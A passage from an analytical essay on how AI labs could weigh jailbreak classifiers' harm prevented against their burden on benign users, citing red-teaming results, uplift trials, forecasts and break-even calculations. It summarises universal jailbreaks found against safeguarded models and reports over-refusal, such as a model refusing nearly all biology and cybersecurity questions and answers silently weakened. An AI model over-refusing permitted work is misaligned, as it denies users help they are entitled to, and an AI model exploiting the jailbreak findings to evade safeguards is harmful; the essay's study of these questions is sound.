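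Anthropic doesn't claim that any of these scientists meant harm. It calls the cases evidence of states' interest in using the model for dual-use research, "not of the imminence of biological threats currently uplifted by Claude." It also searched 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The classifiers denied or weakened help with worrying research in two of the five cases. But outsiders can't tell whether any of the five would have led to a weapon, so the cases could add between zero and five to *N*.

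### What hours of expert effort measure

Red-teaming provides evidence about *k*, the share of attackers the safeguards stop. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. AISI's experts needed 10 minutes to make the first system answer requests about biological misuse. The second took them more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new jailbreak.

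Defenses have improved unevenly. AISI found that basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems, and that protection was often weaker outside biology. More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. In one competition, capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks. The strength of a system's safeguards seems to depend mostly on how much its developer has invested in them.

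Making a jailbreak take longer to find does not stop proportionally more attacks. Suppose that, of 100 people who want harmful help from a model, 70 would give up within 10 minutes, another 25 within 7 hours, and five would keep trying for weeks. If they all worked as fast as AISI's experts, the older system would stop 70 of them and the newer one 95. Making the jailbreak take 40 times as long to find would stop only about a third more people, and the remaining five are probably the most dangerous.

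Most attackers are slower than AISI's experts, so both systems would probably stop more people than this. But if one of the five published their jailbreak, the newer system might stop almost nobody until the company fixed the weakness.

The number of people looking for a jailbreak matters as well as the hours each one spends. Anthropic's first classifiers withstood more than 3,000 hours of paid red-teaming, but a later version lasted about five days once the public could attack it. To convert red-team hours into a value for *k*, a company would need to know how long real attackers persist. It could partly estimate this by measuring how long banned users kept trying after their first block.

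### Whether jailbroken answers are any good

Safeguards can reduce harm even when an attacker gets past them, if the jailbreak makes the model's answers worse. Testing this directly is difficult because researchers can't safely check whether bomb instructions work. In *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025), Nikolić, Sun and colleagues avoided this problem by training models to refuse harmless questions with known answers, in subjects such as mathematics and biology. They then tried eight existing jailbreaks on five sets of questions and graded the answers.

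The jailbreaks consistently made the answers less accurate, a loss called the jailbreak tax. In mathematics, accuracy fell by up to 92%. If an unprotected model would get 90 of 100 problems right, that loss would leave about 7 right. Every jailbreak got past the mathematics refusals, so a study that checked only for this would have counted right and wrong answers alike as successes.

The 92% loss is the largest, however, and not typical. AISI found that its universal jailbreaks obtained answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. The findings are compatible because AISI's experts looked for jailbreaks that preserved accuracy, while Nikolić and colleagues tested a selection of existing ones. An expert may therefore lose almost no accuracy, even though a novice who copies a poor jailbreak may get bad advice.

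Bad advice may also hinder a weapon-maker more than it would a student. A student can look up the answer to a mathematics problem, but a novice building a weapon may not discover a mistake until the weapon fails.

### Whether the model would have helped

Safeguards can't prevent more harm than an unprotected model would add. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of how much models help novices. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience. For eight weeks, they attempted laboratory tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, and half could also use the leading models of summer 2025. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial tested something close to the help a jailbreak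 would unlock.

Of the 77 people with models, 4 completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without. People with models did better on four of the five individual tasks and were more likely to reach almost every intermediate step. Even so, both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

So few people finished that the trial could have missed a substantial effect. To reliably detect a doubling of the 6.6% success rate, it would have needed roughly 320 people in each group. Pooling the results from all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models multiplied the chance of completing the core tasks by 1.32, with a plausible range of 0.69 to 2.35. Applied to the 6.6% rate, that range gives success rates of 4.6% to 15.5%.

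The models' mistakes partly explain why they didn't help novices more in the lab. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a task in which participants had to choose pieces of DNA and join them. The original analysis counted 56 participants with access to models as having requested the right materials, but only 12 succeeded, which suggested that most of them lacked practical skill. The participants' notebooks showed that only 29 had used the right pieces and the right method, so the success rate among people with a workable plan was about 41%, not 21%. Models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, so the trial may understate how much current models would help.

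Models help novices much more with work on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that access to models raised novices' accuracy about 3.5-fold, from about 5% to over 17%. They describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. The participants got this help even though the models had safeguards.

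| Study and measure | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues, all three core laboratory tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Hong and colleagues, growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Zhang and colleagues, all computer-based tasks | about 5% | over 17% |
| Zhang and colleagues, virology test (average score) | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Zhang and colleagues, human pathogen test (average score) | 10.4% | 41.3% |

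Other studies of uplift also have mixed results. AISI found that non-experts using models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory plan for recovering a virus. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a laboratory study of eight people that found no uplift, and a trial that reported uplift ratios of 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for the stronger Opus 4. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) concludes that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work.

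Most of this evidence concerns novices, whereas Anthropic's five biology cases involved working scientists. Scientists already have practical skills and may need only the knowledge a model can supply, so the laboratory trial could greatly understate the uplift they would get. But they may also need less help. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* calls for pilot studies with experts and warns that nobody yet knows whether such laboratory trials overestimate or underestimate real effects. It also advises companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows that they urgently need them.

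### Expert forecasts

No experiment can measure the risk of a real epidemic, so researchers have asked people to forecast it. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 experts gave a median forecast of 0.3% for the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths. The median rose to 1.5% when they assumed that models had reached several hypothetical capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

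On these figures, safeguards that removed all of the added risk would lower the annual chance of such an epidemic by 1.2 percentage points. At 100,000 deaths per epidemic, that would save an average of 1,200 lives a year, which is a rough limit on what safeguards could achieve. Removing a tenth of the added risk would save an average of 120 lives a year.

But the forecasts are a weak basis for such a calculation. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results of the laboratory trial. Thirty were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, and the rest were experts in biosecurity or virology. The median forecast was that 27% of participants with models would complete the core tasks, about five times the actual figure, and the virologists overestimated the most.

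Of the 65 people who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their forecast of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Their median forecast would be 0.7% if a later trial found that models raised success from 5% to 25%. This is below the 1.5% in the earlier study, but that study asked different people about different capabilities.

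Individual forecasts also varied widely around the medians. In the first survey by Parry and colleagues, a quarter of forecasters put the risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter at 1% or more, a 200-fold difference. The survey's definition of a human-caused outbreak also included laboratory accidents, which safeguards against deliberate misuse may do little to prevent.

### What attackers can use instead

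How much misuse a block prevents depends on the next best model the attacker can use. The chikungunya researchers could turn to a competitor's model, so they may have lost little help. The bird flu researcher had to use much weaker versions of Claude and lost most of the potential help. Anthropic said that when the US government acted over the Fable 5 bypass, weaker models could already do the same work. If so, blocking the bypass would not have kept attackers from doing that work.

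Open-weight models are the most obvious alternative. AISI found them particularly hard to protect, partly because a developer can't fix copies people have already downloaded. One defense is to remove dangerous material from the training data, so the model never learns it. In October 2026, AISI reported that this worked for open-weight protein models without removing much useful ability, but that further training might undo it.

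Anterola and colleagues multiply their estimates of harm by a value for the type of access. The value is 1 for a model that the public can use through a company's own service. It is lower for restricted access and can be higher for open weights. An open-weight model with a value of 3, for example, would have three times the estimated harm of the same model behind a company's service. The researchers chose these values as illustrations and did not measure them.

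Capabilities can also spread when one company trains a model on the answers of another company's model. Anthropic reports that models copied this way from a leading model can help people achieve dangerous capabilities but do not inherit its safeguards. It attributes more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to copying by Alibaba. Anthropic competes with Alibaba and has an interest in making this practice look dangerous. But if Anthropic is right, a safeguard on Claude may prevent misuse of a capability only until a rival copies that capability.

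Some developers now test directly whether a new model would add to what attackers already have. The AI company Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial that compared Beam with Kimi K3, an existing model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Novices had five hours to plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus with help from one of the two models. They did no laboratory work, and the trial was too small to give a statistically significant result.

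Comparing each release only with existing models can hide a gradual increase in risk. If five successive models each gave attackers 10% more help than the one before, each release would look like a small change, but the fifth would give 61% more help than the model before the first. A company should therefore also compare its model with what attackers could do at some fixed earlier date.

Even temporary protection can be useful. AISI argues that strong safeguards on the best models can create an "adaptation buffer", a period in which defenders know about a dangerous capability but most attackers can't yet use it. Suppose a new capability would cause $200 million of harm a year until defenders adapt, which takes them two years. If attackers get it immediately, the total harm is $400 million. If safeguards delay attackers by six months and defenders start work at once, the total falls to $300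 million. If defenders wait for the first attack before they start, the harm begins six months later but still totals $400 million.

### Turning evasion effort into expected harm

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* shows how a developer could combine several of these kinds of evidence. It considers novices who have less than $30,000 and spend more than two weeks on an attack. Experts estimate the number of attempts a year (*a*), the damage from a successful one (*D*), how long attackers are willing to spend, and how likely they are to succeed in that time without the AI model. Tests of the AI model without safeguards show how much faster novices could progress with it and how many harmful requests they would make each day (*Q*). Red-teaming then gives *E*(*r*), the total time needed to get past the safeguards for *r* requests.

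The model assumes that safeguards slow attackers down without changing what they ask. An attacker who needs *r* answers would take *r*/*Q* days with an unprotected model, and *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) days with a protected one. So

chance of success with safeguards after *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) days = chance of success without safeguards after *r*/*Q* days

The expected harm per year is *a* × *D* × the average chance of success across attackers who give up at different times.

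Suppose ten novices a year each spend 20 weeks on an attack that would kill 1,000 people. With an unprotected model, each has a 2% chance of success after 10 weeks and a 5% chance after 20. The safeguards double the time they need, so after 20 weeks they have made 10 weeks' progress.

| Situation | Chance of success after 20 weeks | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 1% | 100 |
| Unprotected model | 5% | 500 |
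| Protected model | 2% | 200 |

The safeguards prevent an average of 300 deaths a year, and the protected model still adds 100. In a safety case, the developer has to show that the remaining risk, those 100 added deaths, is acceptably low. But the developer needs the figure for deaths prevented to decide whether the safeguards justify their burden on benign users.

The paper also simulates what would happen if someone found a universal jailbreak after release. With its example inputs, the risk took three months to rise above the acceptable limit, because novices need a long time to complete an attack. A developer that could fix the problem or restrict access within one month would therefore act in time. The simulation does not cover attacks that need only a few answers, which the paper leaves for future work.

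The paper calls its approach "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters". Its estimate of deaths prevented is proportional to the number of attempts, so if experts are unsure whether there are ten attempts a year or one every ten years, the estimate could be 300 a year or 3. The calculation also assumes that attackers keep working on the protected AI model. If half switched to an equally capable unprotected one, the safeguards in the example would save 150 lives a year instead of 300.

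In a safety case, it makes sense for a developer to assume many misuse attempts and severe damage, to avoid underestimating the risk. But the same assumptions exaggerate the benefit of a filter, so a developer that used them to justify blocking benign users would block too many.

### What the absence of disasters shows

No publicly known biological attack with mass casualties has involved a language model. Supporters of strict safeguards can credit the safeguards, while critics can argue that few people try or that models would not have helped them much. A few years without an attack can't show who is right, because even if the annual risk of a large human-caused epidemic were 1.5%, the chance of four years without one would be about 94%.

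Experience with unprotected models is more informative. Once an open-weight model is as capable as last year's best protected model, the protected model's safeguards can no longer explain the absence of attacks that use those capabilities. Several years without such attacks would then suggest that few people try or that the capabilities add little. But attacks can take a long time to prepare, and this comparison can't show what people would do with capabilities that only the strongest protected models have.

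Better records of attempts would help. Companies could have experts review suspicious conversations and report how many separate people or groups seriously sought help with an attack, and how many of them stopped, reworded their requests or moved to a weaker model after being blocked. If several companies compared these records, they could see whether people who disappeared from one service turned up on another. If many serious attempts ended at a block, with no sign of the same people elsewhere, that would be evidence that the defenses work. If a thorough search found almost no serious attempts, the second explanation would be more likely.

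Police and intelligence agencies could add evidence from failed plots, including which models the plotters used and what they did after a refusal. Investigators may be able to see the whole attempt, whereas a company sees only the conversations on its own service.

A randomised trial could measure the safeguards' effect directly. Hong and colleagues compared people who had only the internet with people who also had largely unprotected models. A new trial could add a third group with protected models. To keep the trial safe, researchers could train the models and classifiers to block a harmless laboratory task, much as Nikolić and colleagues trained models to refuse mathematics. If participants could also switch to any open-weight model, the difference between the protected and unprotected groups would show how much the safeguards achieve when people can look for help elsewhere.

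## How a lab could put both sides in one account

Critics of a jailbreak defense usually cite the benign requests it blocks, and supporters cite the attacks it might stop. The company that runs the model can estimate both, because it has the blocked requests, records of what users did next, and the results of its own red-teaming.

### An inequality that counts everyone

Herley compared the effort that security advice demands of users with the losses it could save. For a jailbreak defense, the savings must include harm to people who never used the model. Over a year, a safeguard is worthwhile if

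total cost to users < expected harm without the safeguard − expected harm with it

The burden on users includes lost time, abandoned work, lost privacy and the computing power the safeguard needs, whether customers or the company pay for it. The harm on the right includes harm to anyone, and any harm the safeguard itself causes reduces its benefit.

Both sides of the account also depend on what would happen otherwise. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, defended Fable's fallbacks by arguing, "The alternative to Fable was never Mythos. The alternative is Opus." This is the right comparison when a company decides whether to release a model at all, but when it decides how strict a released model's filter should be, every avoidable fallback counts as a loss.

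### Measuring the cost to users

Before launching a new model, a company can use a shadow deployment to count the requests that a new classifier would block in each product. The count may be too low, because a better model attracts harder work. Biologists who found the old model useless for designing proteins may bring those questions to the new one, so the company should count again after launch. It should also test the complete system, since *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* found that testing safeguards separately greatly underestimated how many benign requests they refused together.

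Experts then label a random sample of the blocked requests as harmful, benign but inside the safety margin, or benign and outside it. Both kinds of benign request count as losses to users, who miss out on an answer either way. If experts find 950 benign requests in a sample of 1,000, the true share is probably between about 94% and 96%, which is precise enough for this purpose.

Mistaken labels are a bigger problem than sampling error. In an example from Irregular's *Same Request, Different Outcome*, a framework for cybersecurity refusals, three leading models refused one prompt but complied with another that asked for identical actions and stated a different intention. Reviewers who rely on the user's stated purpose could make the same mistake. Irregular's framework instead uses criteria such as how much an answer would help defenders and how often legitimate users are likely to ask for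 it. Two reviewers should label each request independently, and the lab should publish how often they disagreed.

The company also needs to know how much each block costs. It can check its logs to see how long users took to get a usable answer and whether they gave up, and it can run a short survey to ask some of them what happened next. The table gives invented figures for 1,000 benign blocks, valuing time at $15 an hour.

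| What happened after the block | Number of blocks | Time lost each time | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| User soon got a usable answer | 800 | 2 minutes | $400 |
| User got one after several attempts | 150 | 20 minutes | $750 |
| User abandoned the task | 50 | 2 hours | $1,500 |

Blocks cost $2.65 on average, although the typical block costs only 50 cents. The 5% of blocks that ended in an abandoned task account for more than half of the total. A company that surveys only active users would miss many of the people who abandoned tasks, and so would underestimate the cost.

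Refusals and fallbacks need separate figures, because a user who gets a weaker answer usually loses less than one who gets none. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Vals AI handled this difference by publishing two sets of scores for Fable 5. One included the fallback model's answers, and the other counted every refusal as a failure. A lab could calculate its users' losses both ways to get a lower and an upper estimate.

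Neither figure covers answers that a safeguard weakens without notifying the user, a problem Willison (2026) raised when Fable 5 came out. The company has to log these cases itself and ask experts how much worse the answers were.

Even good logs don't show what a user would have achieved without the block. The company can find this out for requests in the outer part of the safety margin by running the randomised experiment described earlier.

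Running classifiers can cost more than the benign requests they block. Suppose a company spends $2 billion a year running a model, and its classifiers add 1% to that, or $20 million. If each benign block costs a user $1.50, 5,000 a day would cost users $2.7 million a year.

Customers can report what they spend on storage, legal advice and extra staff, but the loss of privacy from knowing that a reviewer might open their conversation has no market price. The company could leave this loss out of the dollar total and instead report how many conversations it stored and how many its staff read.

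The company should break all these results down by profession, language and product, because an average can hide a heavy burden on a small group. Fable 5 fell back in fewer than 5% of sessions at launch, yet Vals AI reported that it refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. The same can happen with languages. If a classifier wrongly blocks 0.04% of requests in the languages that make up 98% of traffic, and 0.54% in the rest, the overall rate is only 0.05%, even though requests in the less common languages are wrongly blocked more than 13 times as often.

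### Estimating the harm prevented

Some companies already have to produce much of the misuse side of the account. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how developers can show that they comply with the European Union's AI law. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to tell the EU's AI Office how a model's risks compare with and without its safeguards. They may express a risk as a range of probabilities multiplied by a range of damage in euros.

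A company could produce such a range with the method in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, which converts red-teaming results into expected harm. It would run the method with low, middle and high values for each input. According to the paper, evaluations with overly cautious assumptions risk "crying wolf". A company should therefore choose its filter's strictness from its best estimates and report the worst case separately.

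Ordinary cybercrime is common enough to provide a starting point. Anterola and colleagues cite an estimate that it costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. A filter that prevented 1 part in 100,000 of that would save about $5 million a year, with a range of $1 million to $10 million. If the filter cost users $2.7 million, the savings would exceed that cost at the middle estimate but not at the lowest. The real saving would be smaller, because the estimate includes spending on security, which one company's filter would hardly change. The 1 in 100,000 is also a guess, which a company would have to replace with evidence about how many criminals its filter stops.

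For a catastrophe that has never happened, the company can instead calculate how much its safeguard would have to reduce the risk to justify the burden on users, then ask experts whether a reduction of that size is plausible.

### A break-even example

Every input in this example is assumed. A safeguard blocks 5,000 benign requests a day, and each block costs the user $1.50. The yearly cost is

5,000 × $1.50 × 365 = about $2.7 million

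The safeguard is meant to prevent a catastrophe that would do $10 billion of damage. It breaks even if it lowers the yearly probability of that catastrophe by

$2.7 million / $10 billion = about 0.027 percentage points, or 1 in 3,650

If the safeguard instead blocks 1 million benign requests a day, the yearly cost is about $548 million, and the safeguard has to lower the probability by about 5.5 percentage points. The table changes one input at a time.

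| Change from the first case | Yearly cost | Reduction in yearly probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | $2.7 million | 1 in 3,650 |
| 1 million benign blocks a day | $548 million | 1 in 18 |
| Each block costs $0.15 | $0.27 million | 1 in 36,500 |
| Each block costs $150 | $274 million | 1 in 37 |
| Catastrophe does $1 billion of damage | $2.7 million | 1 in 365 |
| Catastrophe does $1 trillion of damage | $2.7 million | 1 in 365,000 |
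| Classifiers add $20 million of computing | $22.7 million | 1 in 440 |

The lowest damage figure has some legal basis. According to Anterola and colleagues, laws in California and New York define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than $1 billion in damage or to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people.

Expert forecasts give some idea of which reductions are plausible. In the survey from the previous section, the median forecast for the annual risk of a major human-caused epidemic was 1.2 percentage points higher if models gained certain capabilities. In the first case, the safeguard would have to remove about 2% of that added risk, which seems achievable. With 1 million blocks a day, it would have to remove more than four times the added risk, which is impossible.

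But that second verdict depends on the $10 billion damage estimate. The epidemic in the survey killed 100,000 people. If preventing a death is worth $10 million, the damage is $1 trillion, and even the filter with 1 million blocks a day needs to remove less than 5% of the added risk to be worthwhile. A company can measure the number of blocks to within a few percent, but reasonable people may disagree about the damage by a factor of 100. Better measurement of the burden on users will therefore settle only some cases.

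### Comparing two levels of strictness

A company usually has to decide whether to make an existing filter stricter, rather than whether to have one, so it needs to know the added cost and the added benefit. In the next example, again with invented inputs, each block costs $1.50 and the catastrophe would do $10 billion of damage.

| | No filter | Lenient filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|
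| Benign requests blocked per day | 0 | 5,000 | 50,000 |
| Yearly cost to users | $0 | $2.7 million | $27.4 million |
| Yearly probability of catastrophe | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| Expected harm prevented per year | $0 | $20 million | $30 million |
| Benefit minus cost | $0 | $17.3 million | $2.6 million |

The strict filter is better than no filter, because it prevents $30 million of expected harm and costs $27.4 million. But moving from the lenient filter to the strict one adds $24.6 million in costs and only $10 million in benefits, so the company should keep the lenient one. A company that published only the comparison with no filter could justify a setting that is much too strict.

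The strict filter would be the better choice if it lowered the probability by at least a further 0.25 percentage points, instead of 0.1. Experts may disagree about the size of this reduction, and the way the company combines their estimates can determine which filter it chooses. Suppose nine experts expect a further reduction of 0.01 points and a tenth expects 3 points. The median is 0.01, which favours the lenient filter, but the average is 0.31, which favours the strict one. The average is the right figure for calculating expected harm if each expert is equally likely to be correct. However, the choice then depends on one person's judgement, so the company should publish all the estimates and examine the tenth expert's reasons before it blocks another 45,000 requests a day.

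### What companies and public bodies report now

Anthropic publishes some figures on both kinds of error. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that the model refused malicious cybersecurity requests in Claude Code much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 did, but also refused benign requests more often.

There is less information about classifiers. In the summary of the Fable 5.1 system card, Anthropic compared false positives with those of earlier models but gave no figures. The August biology update did include a figure, the 85% drop in fallbacks. But that could mean a drop from 10% of biology requests to 1.5%, or from 1% to 0.15%, and the first would leave ten times as many requests blocked.

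Outsiders have tried to measure how often classifiers block harmless requests. In *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, seconds0 sent Fable 5 harmless multiple-choice questions and counted how many the classifier blocked in each subject. seconds0 warns that Anthropic can change the classifier without changing the model, so the rates apply only to the time of the test. Companies should therefore attach a date and a classifier version to every rate they publish. The test also can't show how often real users are blocked, which only the company can measure.

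Official guidance concentrates on whether safeguards stop attackers. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends that a developer state what its safeguards must prevent, list those safeguards, gather evidence that they work, plan regular reassessments, and decide whether all this is sufficient. None of these five steps covers the burden on benign users.

A draft guide from NIST, the US government's standards agency, came closer. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) acknowledges that some safeguards involve tradeoffs in cost, transparency, researchers' access and users' privacy. It recommends that developers gather evidence that a safeguard works before relying on it, and consider a larger margin of safety for more severe or less certain risks. Its practices for choosing and disclosing safeguards don't include counting the benign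 requests that safeguards block.

The EU code also addresses this problem in its introduction, which encourages methods that reduce biological risks "without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities" and says that such precision takes more work than cruder methods. But none of the code's ten commitments requires companies to measure a false-positive rate. Companies do have to list the topics on which a model should refuse, and they may collect user feedback as part of monitoring the model's risks. The European Commission notes that the safety chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models, which are also the companies most likely to use broad filters.

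Industry guidance has the same gap. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, reports that its members balance lower risk against useful capabilities and test safeguards singly and together. But it says the purpose of those tests is to check whether a safeguard reduces risk as intended. Among academic researchers, Wang and colleagues do propose including the false-positive rate in every evaluation.

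A company that follows all the official guidance can therefore show in detail that its filter is strong enough without ever asking whether it is too strong. To answer that question, it would have to publish the number of benign requests it blocks, the time and work that users lose, the results for the worst-affected groups, and its estimate of the harm prevented. Anthropic has published parts of this for Fable, but not enough for an outsider to judge whether the harm prevented outweighs the burden on benign users.

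### Objections to the calculation

A company can make the choice clear without converting lives and time into dollars, which some people consider meaningless or even offensive because the two have no common unit. If the $10 billion catastrophe in the example stands for 1,000 deaths, the strict filter prevents one more death a year on average than the lenient filter. It also blocks another 16.4 million benign requests, and at six minutes each, users lose about 1.6 million hours.

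A stronger version of the objection is that no number of small annoyances can outweigh a death. A company that took this literally would have to refuse any question whose answer had a tiny chance of contributing to a death, including questions about ladders and driving. Governments don't follow such a rule either. The US Department of Transportation, for example, puts a dollar value on preventing a death when it assesses safety regulations. Some blocks are also more than small annoyances, because they delay medical research or the defense of a hospital's computers.

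The objection is more persuasive when the burden falls on a few people. The total burden can look acceptable even if most of it falls on one group of virologists who can no longer do their work with the model. A company could add a separate rule, such as a maximum block rate for any profession, and offer verified access to groups that exceed it.

Companies might also manipulate a published false-positive rate. They could classify more blocked requests as part of the safety margin, replace refusals with fallbacks that they don't count, or test the classifier on easy requests. Moving professionals to a separate programme would lower the public rate without helping those who couldn't join.

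To prevent several of these tricks, the company should count every benign request that did not get the full answer, whatever the reason, and report verified users on a separate line. It should publish the catch rate beside the false-positive rate, because weakening a classifier lowers both. An outside auditor could choose the sample and check the labels. The UK AI Security Institute already recommends that third parties gather or assess the evidence that safeguards work, and those third parties could also check the evidence on benign users.

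Publishing details might also help attackers. They could use a table of catch rates by topic to find where the classifier is weakest, and examples of wrongly allowed requests to learn what wording to use. NIST recommends sharing as much about safeguards as possible without making them ineffective. Under the EU code, the AI Office gets a full report and the public gets a summary, from which companies may remove sensitive details.

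Publishing most figures about benign users would help attackers little. An attacker learns almost nothing from knowing that nurses lose four minutes each time a safeguard blocks them, and he can already find out whether a visible safeguard blocks a particular request by sending it. A company has better reason to keep secret its catch rates on narrow topics, its exact thresholds and the weaknesses it hasn't fixed. It could withhold these and still let an auditor confirm its overall estimate of the harm prevented.

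The last difficulty is that a company loses revenue when customers leave but bears only part of the harm that an attack does to other people. It might therefore make its filters too weak.

The company's accounts can also be biased in the filter's favor, because they also leave out most of the cost of users' wasted time. Suppose each benign block costs the user $1.50 and the company 10 cents in lost revenue. At 5,000 blocks a day, the company loses $182,500 a year and its users lose $2.7 million. Whether the company wants the filter depends on how much of a $10 billion catastrophe it would have to pay for.

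| Loss to the company from a catastrophe | Reduction in yearly probability | Benefit to everyone | Benefit to the company | Worthwhile for everyone | Worthwhile for the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 1 in 1,000 | $10 million | $50,000 | Yes | No |
| $5 billion | 1 in 10,000 | $1 million | $500,000 | No | Yes |

In the first case, the company would reject a filter that society should want. In the second, it fears lawsuits and new regulation so much that it would adopt a filter that does more harm to its users than it prevents overall.

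Making companies liable for more of the harm would correct only the first mistake. To correct both, someone other than the company should choose the values for harm and for users' time, and the company should apply them to its own measurements. The AI Office could choose these values for companies that sign the EU code, since it already receives their estimates of risk with and without safeguards. It would only have to ask them to estimate the time users lose to safeguards as well.
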